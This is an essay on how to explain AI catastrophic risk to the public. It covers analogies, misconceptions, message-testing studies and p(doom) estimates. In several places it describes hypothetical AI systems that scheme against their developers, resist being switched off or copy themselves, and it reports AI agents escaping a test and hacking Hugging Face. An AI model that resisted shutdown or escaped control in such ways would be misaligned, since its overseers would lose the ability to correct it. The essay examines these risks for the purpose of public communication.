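In a slide for a talk on AI, Russell asks, "Are gorillas glad they created humans?" He calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with the gorillas' forests, and few of those people wish gorillas harm. The Next Web's review of the book describes the problem as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. In AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, Russell said it "doesn't take a genius" to realise that making something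 smarter than yourself might be a problem.

Russell uses the gorillas to help people imagine losing control, and so to support the claim about catastrophe. But gorillas never designed people, chose their training or tested them. The slide is also wrong to say that gorillas created people, since the two species share an ancestor. If developers can give a machine the goals they intend, they have what the gorillas lacked, so anyone who relies on this comparison is assuming that alignment fails. People also owe their power more to language, numbers and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge than to individual cleverness, so a sceptic can fairly ask whether a clever machine would have similar advantages. Listeners may also picture a rival species competing for territory, which is not Russell's argument.

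In a 2025 interview with CBS News, Geoffrey Hinton compared humanity to somebody raising a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless he can be sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up. Hinton argues that good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave, and that the time to act is while the system is still weak. The comparison covers resistance to correction as well as catastrophe, since the owner of a full-grown tiger can no longer make it do anything.

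Everybody knows how tiger cubs turn out, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the comparison assumes what a sceptic doubts. A cub also grows whether or not its owner wants it to, whereas a more capable AI system exists only if somebody decides to build it. Of all these images, the tiger is the most likely to leave a listener thinking that the danger is a predator's instinct, though it is also perhaps the easiest to remember. An explainer who uses it should quickly add a reason why a machine with no instincts might still be dangerous.

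### What listeners bring with them

How a comparison affects listeners depends on what they already think AI is. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of the technology. They gathered 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. A program turned each word into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to words with similar uses, and then grouped the words into clusters. The researchers treated each cluster as a topic and labelled it with the words closest to it. They used these topics to structure 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals. Thirty of the interviews took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

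The interviews revealed four challenges. The field moves too fast to follow, and one participant who worked on AI policy joked that he had difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend". People struggle to explain AI outside their own group; a participant called Meera tells her family only that she sells data. They can't agree on who is responsible for harm because, as a salesman named Simon put it, developers build "bits on bits on bits on bits" and nobody understands the whole. They also find it hard to trade off goals such as fairness and accuracy, so they tend to leave the decision to somebody else.

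Anthis and colleagues also found three debates in the texts and interviews. The debate over *method* is about whether AI should follow rules that experts write or develop its abilities from data. The debate over *mind* is about whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The debate over *morality* is mostly about whether to slow or speed up development. When participants discussed moral questions at all, they tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, rarely both.

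Explainers who use the usual comparisons take sides in these debates, perhaps without noticing. Describing AI as "grown" takes a position on how it is made. Comparing AI to gorillas or tigers treats it as a creature, and a listener who sees it as a tool may not follow the argument any further. One participant, Sergio, called talk of AI coworkers "a marketing ploy".

The study can't show how common any of these views are. The researchers recruited professionals through LinkedIn events, half of the participants lived in the United States, and one researcher coded all the interviews. But the study does show that people who work with AI can still be confused about it.

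### Four misconceptions

Air Mail's *The View from Here*, an August 2026 article about Russell, suggests that Hollywood may be partly to blame for misconceptions about intelligent machines. Russell rejected three of them in a 2019 article, which The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019) reproduces. He wrote that the problem is not the humanoid robot that "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans".

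García Martínez also found that some people think a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, which here means deceiving its developers in pursuit of a goal. She answers that a system can simply infer that the strategy its developer intended isn't the one that best serves its long-term goals. This is correct, but a newcomer will wonder where the long-term goals came from. It is simpler to say that a chess program can beat you without being aware that it is playing. This leaves open whether AI could be conscious, since the concern doesn't depend on it. A system could also do harm without malice, just as builders who drain a pond harm the frogs without having anything against them.

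The idea that the danger must be a robot is now easy to correct, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face had no bodies and did everything over a network. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier makes a more serious version of the argument in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the essay to which Russell's Midas passage replied. He asks readers to imagine cheap, 3D-printed drones that kill people, and argues that it makes little difference whether terrorists or an AI system sends them out. He thinks the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, is what matters, so society should control the drones and stop fantasising about the algorithm. Limits on dangerous equipment would help in either case, but controlling the drones would not stop an AI system from acting through people, by persuading or paying them, or through any machine already connected to a network.

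The hardest misconception to correct is that AI does what somebody programmed it to do. That belief is true of most software, and professionals share it. A participant called Paul told Anthis and colleagues that AI can't be an agent of evil "when it's just doing as it was told", and that the blame lies with whoever gave the order. Russell's article even encourages this view by saying that machines have no objectives of their own and that people give them objectives. A correction that stays close to the facts is that people program the training, which then produces the behaviour. This doesn't contradict Paul about blame, because a company, such as a carmaker, can be responsible for what its product does without having intended it.

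These sentences won't stop people from seeing AI as humanlike. Anthis and colleagues doubt anyone can end the habit, and suggest steering people towards mental pictures that match what the systems can do.

### Inferential distance

*Inferential distance* is the number of steps between what listeners already accept and the conclusion the speaker wants them to reach. The term comes from an essay by Yudkowsky, whom García Martínez quotes as saying that explainers usually go one step back when they need to go back two or more. For a listener who knows only ordinary software, the chain to the alignment concern might run like this:

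1. People usually write software line by line, so they can find the line that causes a problem and change it.
2. Developers make modern AI systems differently. They write a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well.
3. Nobody can read the finished numbers well enough to say what the system will pursue in situations that nobody has tested.
4. Companies are making these systems better at planning and at acting without supervision, and may one day make them better at it than people.
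5. A system that plans well and steadily pursues something nobody intended has a reason to stop people from correcting it, and will act on that reason. *(Sceptics most often reject this step.)*
6. If such a system is capable enough, people could lose control of it and die on an enormous scale.

The first three steps describe how people make software today, and few experts would dispute them. People who think the concern is premature mainly doubt that the future in step 4 is close. Those who think it is overstated usually object to step 5, because it requires a goal that stays the same from one situation to the next. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, told Anthis and colleagues in 2023 that these systems are a "cacophony" of ten million personalities and probably have no overarching goal. If he is right, step 3 still holds and such systems will do things nobody wanted, but they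 won't reliably work towards anything, including their own survival.

Step 2 is the easiest to make vivid, so explainers are tempted to spend most of their time on it. This doesn't help a listener who accepts step 2 but doubts step 5. A listener can also find each step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. For example, someone who gives steps 4, 5 and 6 a 70% chance each, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in three.

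A listener may be missing a step that has nothing to do with technology. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's AI system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. His objection was about how companies behave, so no amount of detail about training would have answered it. She learned of his assumption only because he stated it, and she advises asking about vague objections instead of accepting them.

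### Two words that mislead

García Martínez tells explainers to replace jargon such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions. "Alignment" is harder to deal with because it sounds like plain English. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, identify three things that researchers mean by it:

- *Task reliability*: the system does what people want it to do. By this standard, a chatbot that makes up facts is misaligned.
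- *Social judiciousness*: the system's use doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society, such as polarisation or discrimination.
- *Takeover avoidance*: the system doesn't work towards undesirable effects in the world. Researchers who use the word this way worry mostly about future systems that are too capable for people to control.

The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among researchers worried about AI takeover. Other groups later adopted it and gave it other meanings, which can conflict. A video site's algorithm that keeps people watching by showing them extreme content may be doing what its developers wanted, so it can be reliable and socially harmful at once. Reducing a chatbot's factual errors makes it more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation. But it also makes the chatbot more competent, which someone worried about takeover may not want without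 other safeguards.

This matters when a policymaker hears that a company has "improved alignment" or that a law requires it. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing these meanings. An auditor checking for demographic bias needs quite different methods from one checking whether a system can copy itself to other computers, and a system could pass either audit and fail the other. It is less certain how often the aims conflict. Jha and colleagues argue from examples, and they say researchers still have to measure the link between fewer errors and a greater ability to scheme. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data, serves several aims. With a general audience, it is safer to avoid the word "alignment" and say what the system should or shouldn't do.

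"Superintelligence" has the opposite problem, because it sounds like nothing in ordinary life. To Lanier it sounds like a religion in which a being with supreme power arrives at the end of days and people should live in "terrified awe" of it. He adds that the vocabulary of AI makes it hard for people to separate this mythology from the technical work. The Twitter data of Anthis and colleagues partly fit his complaint. In the topic they labelled "existential risk", the nearest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Sergio told them that when he hears "catastrophic" or other "big sounding words", he stops paying attention altogether.

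The warning can also get lost when people repeat it. Anthis and colleagues suggest that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may be shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which some investors will take as good news. An explainer could instead say "AI that is better than people at almost everything". A message test could show whether listeners take that wording more seriously.

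### An explanation in 150 words

The following text is for a stranger who has used a chatbot and knows nothing else about the subject.

Programmers write most software line by line, so when something goes wrong they can find the faulty line and fix it. Companies make AI systems such as ChatGPT by writing a training process instead, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know what the system will do in every new situation. Some chatbots, for example, have encouraged the delusions of people in a mental health crisis, although their makers tried to prevent it. Companies are now building AI that carries out long tasks by itself. If a far more capable system ended up with the wrong goal, it might stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't reach the goal once it was off. It wouldn't have to be conscious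 or hate anyone to do this. Some experts think this could kill everyone, and others think that very unlikely.

| Line | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- |
| "Programmers write most software..." | Large conventional programs also have faults that take months to find, so the contrast is partly one of degree. |
| "Companies make AI systems..." | Engineers still write the software around the system by hand, including filters and permissions that limit what it can do. |
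| "They write a training process..." | Training has several stages. The system learns to predict text, then to imitate examples, then to give answers that people rate highly. "Good" means good in the eyes of whoever does the rating. |
| "Nobody can yet read..." | Researchers can read a little, and tests tell them a lot about behaviour even where they can't read the numbers. |
| "Some chatbots, for example..." | How rare these cases are, and whether they come from anything like a goal or are just errors. |
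| "Companies are now building..." | How well these systems work, how closely people watch them and how soon they might become far more capable. |
| "If a far more capable system..." | Most of the dispute. The system might have no lasting goal, or training might have taught it to accept being switched off. |
| "It wouldn't have to be conscious..." | Why a system that hates nobody would harm people. The usual answer is that it would use resources they need to live. |
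| "Some experts think..." | Who the experts are, how likely they think it is, how the deaths would come about and what anyone could do to prevent them. |

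## Choosing which danger to put first

A leaflet, a petition or the first minute of a talk usually has room for only one of the several dangers that worry people about AI. A *frame* is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first, which affects the considerations the audience applies to it. A listener who has just heard about redundancies will think about wages and employers, while one who has just heard about a system that nobody could switch off is more likely to think about tests and safeguards. The frame therefore affects what people ask for as well as how worried they are, and a campaigner who considers only how worried they are may end up with supporters whose demands differ from the campaign's.

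### Six frames and the demands they lead to

| Danger or comparison put first | A typical opening | What the audience is likely to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | "AI could kill everyone." | A pause or a ban, probably by treaty |
| Loss of control | "AI agents escaped from a test and hacked a company." | Tests before release, incident reports, a way to shut systems down |
| Misuse | "AI could help a terrorist make a virus." | Limits on who can use the most capable systems, export controls on chips |
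| Jobs | "AI could soon do your job." | Retraining, benefits, a share of the profits |
| Children and mental health | "A teenager died after confiding in a chatbot." | Age limits, parental controls, the right to sue the company |
| Safety rules in other industries | "Electricians have to follow a wiring code. Why not AI companies?" | Standards, inspections, an agency that approves products |

The last column is partly guesswork, but there is some evidence for the jobs frame. An organiser at Working Families Power, an American campaign group, told The New Republic that 70 or 80% of people agree the government should act on job losses from AI. They also want mass retraining, benefits for laid-off workers, and AI companies to pay their own infrastructure and energy costs. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a universal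 basic income and want AI companies to share their profits with the public. A company could accept all of these policies and still build a system it can't control.

Comparing AI with other industries doesn't require specifying a particular danger, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on a rule, and the rule sounds ordinary. But electrical codes grew out of a long record of fires, and there is no such record for the accident that people in this debate fear most. None of the experiments below tested this frame against the others.

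### Eighteen messages in competition

Much of the case for starting with everyday harms rests on a message test from 20 and 21 October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

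Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied least from one wording to another. Messages about existential risk did worst. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

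This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, ranks messages by preference but doesn't measure how much a message changes anyone's mind. Respondents had to name a least compelling message every time, even if all four had impressed them or none had. If 90% of people would sign a petition about jobs and 85% would sign one about extinction, extinction would still rank below jobs. The study had no control group, and the researchers didn't record whether anyone went on to sign or write anything.

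Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, because people chose the other two lines as best and worst almost equally often. The existential risk messages may have been poor examples of their theme too. The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness, because people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

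The researchers work in advocacy and campaigning. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, and their co-authors are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want policies against catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope that the extinction message would fail. But they have a professional interest in showing that campaigns need careful message design. The paper is a preprint, published before peer review.

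A British experiment supports them on extinction but less clearly on jobs. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, a preregistered trial in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which researches social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. The American test had no environmental theme, which may be part of the reason jobs came first there.

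### Fearful, hopeful and everyday articles

An experiment with a control group can show whether talking about extinction is better than saying nothing. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful version dealt only with the danger, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

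The fearful article raised people's estimates of the danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to rate it "extremely low". With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

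All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three weren't statistically significant. Its readers were more inclined to think regulation would work, and they found their article more credible than readers of the fearful one found theirs. The articles had only small effects on people's plans to read more or talk about the danger. Johanna advises caution about the results because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the text could explain a difference.

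Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that people can't take in a message about extinction. Such a message can be the least effective of those tested and still increase support for regulation compared with no message.

In 2025 the journal *Science Communication* published a larger experiment about more everyday matters. In May 2024 the researchers gave roughly 3,000 American adults a one-sentence definition of AI. Of these, 1,330 read nothing more, 829 read a mock news article about AI's benefits, and 877 read one of similar length about its risks. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The risk article warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write.

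On a seven-point scale, the risk article made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative, while the benefit article made them 0.40 points more positive. The risk article also lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, and the benefit article raised it by 0.24. (The paper also reports 0.67 and 0.24 for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.) The effect on views about policy was smaller. Readers of the risk article rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important than the control group did, and the benefit article made no significant difference.

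Bad news shifted people's views about twice as far as good news did, but their expectations of harm moved almost four times as far as their support for regulation. Because the article combined several harms, the experiment can't show which one caused the change, and it didn't compare any of them with extinction. Readers also saw only one side, which rarely happens in a political argument.

### Making a distant danger feel close

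Extinction is worse than job loss, but it is also less familiar and harder to picture in one's own life. If that, rather than its severity, is the obstacle, a speaker could try to make extinction more concrete instead of choosing a different danger.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something like this on two topics other than AI risk. Participants answered questions about their own lives, and a language model then wrote the start of a story in which a policy failure affected them personally. They continued the story themselves, with short suggestions from the model that they could accept or ignore. One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic, and another used the same writing system for an unrelated fantasy, such as meeting a celebrity.

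The experiment on science funding had 1,007 participants, and those in the main group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. The other experiment, about a cyberattack on satellites, had 894 participants. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.36 would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 64th percentile.

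| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How close the risk feels | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed policy views substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also asked different policy questions in the two experiments, which may explain part of the difference. In the science experiment, the effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject. Most people are also unfamiliar with loss of control, so a personal story about it might work well, but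 nobody has shown this.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why the extinction message is weak. They admit that they inferred all three from other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thoughts of death. According to *terror management theory*, reminders of mortality make people defend their self-esteem and cling to what they already believe, so they may dismiss a warning that everyone will die. Johanna's results fit this poorly, since her most frightening article raised the perceived risk the most, although its lower credibility may reflect some resistance. Two of the paper's own examples also fit poorly. The AI story that drew the most public interest, judging by internet searches, was about the suicide of a 16-year-old boy. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite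 *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success. They explain that audiences then still remembered bombed cities, but that familiarity doesn't explain why the thought of death failed to put them off.

Another explanation is that people have poor intuition for exponential growth. If something doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as large after three years. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months will guess 10 times. Experiments have found this error even in highly educated people, so if the growth continues, it probably leads some listeners to think dangerous AI is further off than it is. But the same error should make them underestimate the threat to jobs, and the message about jobs did best in the test. The error also matters little for a message that gives no date.

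The *self-reference effect* is the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this from memory to political engagement. Most people can imagine losing a job or worrying about a child, but few can imagine an AI takeover. This idea has the best support of the three, though the support is still indirect. The satellite experiment shows that support for addressing a risk can grow when people picture it in their own lives, but the science experiment shows that the gain may be very small. In a 2023 study by Choi, which is closer to the subject, people who read that AI's effects would come in the near future saw more risk than people who read about the distant future.

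### Whether to start with jobs or say it outright

People who want to start with familiar harms argue that public attention affects policy. When few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials settle it among themselves, and Trippenbach and colleagues expect them to favour the industry. Worry about jobs or children could force politicians to deal with AI. The resulting laws might require independent audits and tests before release, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers, all of which could also help against loss of control.

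*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent. After Molly Russell's death, her father campaigned against the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The resulting Online Safety Act covered much more than his original complaint, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. This shows that a law can grow, but this one grew to cover other kinds of harmful content, not to control how companies develop AI. The essay makes an exception for lobbying, noting that campaigners have won over parliamentarians by talking about extinction.

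Its comparison of real campaigns is less convincing. The largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction, drew about 300 people to London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and the residents had a particular building to stop.

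Other campaigners want to state the extinction concern directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who make videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Wilson also wants to build his mass movement on the danger itself. Many people will at least agree with the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates a year later, about 40% agreed. But agreeing with a sentence takes little commitment. When pollsters asked Americans why they disagreed with it, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more.

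The best argument for directness is that support won on jobs may not carry over. Someone who joined a campaign to protect jobs will probably accept retraining and a share of the profits as a victory. If halting AI development caused a recession, as some in the debate expect, that supporter would have good reason to oppose the halt. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that a campaign about children could get no further than age limits or parental controls.

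Frames also shape how people picture the technology. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research on how to explain bias in AI. In a pilot with 250 people, the two most effective definitions presented AI as a process for finding patterns in data, and made people less likely to describe it as sentient. That corrects a common misconception, but a listener who now thinks of AI as a way to find patterns may wonder why it would ever resist being switched off.

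A speaker who thinks AI may kill everyone, but talks only about jobs because that message polls better, is hiding the main reason for speaking. Opponents notice this. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, attacked a survey on AI and jobs by Blue Rose Research (2026) because its last slide was about which rhetoric most "increases support for Democrats". *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* reads a British message test as a sign that people who failed to scare the public with extinction are moving on to warfare and the environment. Trippenbach and colleagues openly present everyday harms as a route to policies against catastrophe, so any critic can quote them.

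This objection is weaker against someone who also worries about jobs, or who starts with jobs and mentions extinction later in the same talk. A fair test is whether listeners would feel misled if they later read the speaker's campaign plan.

The danger to put first should depend on what the speaker is asking for. Someone who wants companies to report incidents can start with almost any danger on the list, because reporting helps with most of them. But someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence has to argue for that directly, because an audience worried about jobs or children has no reason to reach that conclusion on its own.

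### Whether September 2026 overturned the 2025 result

The surge in news coverage of extinction in September 2026 doesn't show that the 2025 test was wrong or out of date. The test measured which messages people preferred, and the coverage doesn't show which they would choose now, or that AI has risen among voters' priorities.

The surge does count against a broader claim in the same paper, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the extinction message. It fits better with the paper's use of the *availability heuristic*, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Trippenbach and colleagues used this to explain the interest in suicides linked to chatbots. Until July 2026, there was no equally powerful example of loss of control.

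Focus groups from that summer suggest that the choice of example mattered. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The late July script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script covered present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then told the story of the Hugging Face attack instead of citing the three men. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

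Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figures, and it didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. The second script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The attack may therefore explain only part of the effect. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the campaign may not have needed to convince people about extinction to win support for those measures.

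The 2025 test also had no theme about loss of control in existing systems. A better follow-up would repeat the original 18 messages, add three about the Hugging Face attack, and give a control group nothing to read. Researchers could then ask everyone to sign a real petition for a specific law, which would show whether the attack has made people more willing to act or has only made the warning easier to believe.

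## Presenting probabilities, expert warnings and test results

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's probability estimate but no reasoning for it.

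By 10 September Coxon's post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's argument was not obviously better than theirs. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, because Americans had already turned against data centres. He also cites the *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

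Some people reacted with alarm. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god", Prospect reports. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many others saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder, or as fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated it as closer to a threat. The marketing explanation is less plausible for Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his shares in the company vested.

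Most of this reaction was to the number and the word "kill". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon's argument was more specific. He said that safety work at the two companies is real but inadequate given the pressure on it, that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. Someone could agree with all of this and still think 10% is far too high.

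### What a 10% risk means

*P(doom)* is the informal term for a person's confidence, stated as a probability, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A researcher who says 10% may mean only that the argument for such a catastrophe seems fairly good, that nobody has refuted it, and that the technology has no precedent. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton, after calling 10% not unreasonable, said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

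Most people are used to risk percentages that come from counting cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. A listener who assumes Hubinger's 10% came from a count like this will also take it as a verdict on safety, because nobody should sell a product with a one-in-ten chance of killing its users.

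Even people who follow the subject interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. The estimates also refer to different events. Dario Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction, while Hinton's 10 to 20% is for extinction. Unlike many others, Hubinger's figure has a deadline. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose p(doom) Cosmos Institute puts at 95 to 100%, has argued against the term, according to a forum post titled *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*.

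Converting a ten-year risk into a yearly one makes it easier to compare with other risks. Suppose the figure is exactly 10% and the risk is the same every year. If *p* is the yearly risk, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *p*)^10, which has to equal 0.9. So

*p* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05% a year. This is slightly more than 1% because people face the risk in each later year only if they have survived the earlier ones.

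But few people who worry about superintelligence think the risk is constant. A risk of 0.1% a year for five years and then 2% a year for another five also comes to about 10%. Or a researcher might see a 30% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence this decade and a one-in-three chance that it then kills everyone. That again makes 10%, but the yearly figure is wrong whatever happens, because the risk is almost zero if nobody builds the system and about 33%, perhaps within months, if somebody does. A constant rate also implies that the danger never passes. It would add up to 65% over a century, and people who think the danger lies mainly in the first few superintelligent systems wouldn't accept that.

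The assumption also affects decisions. If the risk builds at a constant rate, delaying a safeguard by a year adds about one percentage point of risk. If the danger arrives with one particular system, the delay adds almost no risk as long as the safeguard is ready before that system is, but could allow the disaster the safeguard was meant to prevent if it isn't.

Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains well why the public was shocked, but it can mislead. Aircraft accident rates are calculated from past flights. If a model has crashed three times in three million flights, its rate is one in a million, and later flights will help show whether that is still right. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no similar record from which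 to calculate a rate. A passenger about to take off is also in danger now, whereas Hubinger was talking about systems that don't exist yet.

Part of the comparison is still valid. No regulator would approve an aircraft whose engineers couldn't say whether the risk was 1% or 20%. A speaker can therefore use the Boeing story to argue that companies should have to show their systems are safe, even if the 10% isn't a measurement.

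### Whether these numbers should guide policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should disregard such estimates. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents. This requires a *reference class*, a set of events similar enough to the one in question. For AI risk, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly industrial accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands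 of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises. We have no equivalent theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of forecasting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38%.

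Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't tell us whom to believe in this case. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Scoring rules give forecasters better scores for putting high probabilities on what then happens. Because the two forecasters differ only on very rare events, they would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common rule, and a trillion under another, before the more accurate one reliably scored better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of small risks is "empirically undetectable".

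This overstates the difficulty. The calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and the rule that needed a hundred million forecasts needs only roughly 100,000. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand are enough. So it is possible to catch people who exaggerate rare dangers. It is much harder to show that someone who forecasts rare earthquakes or bank failures well also judges the risk from superintelligence well.

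Harford describes one attempt to narrow this gap, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Philip Tetlock, who studied the superforecasters, is part of the project. It puts the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of the world's population below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Those figures are no easier to check than Hubinger's, but the same process at least produces estimates for smaller disasters that can later be checked against what happened.

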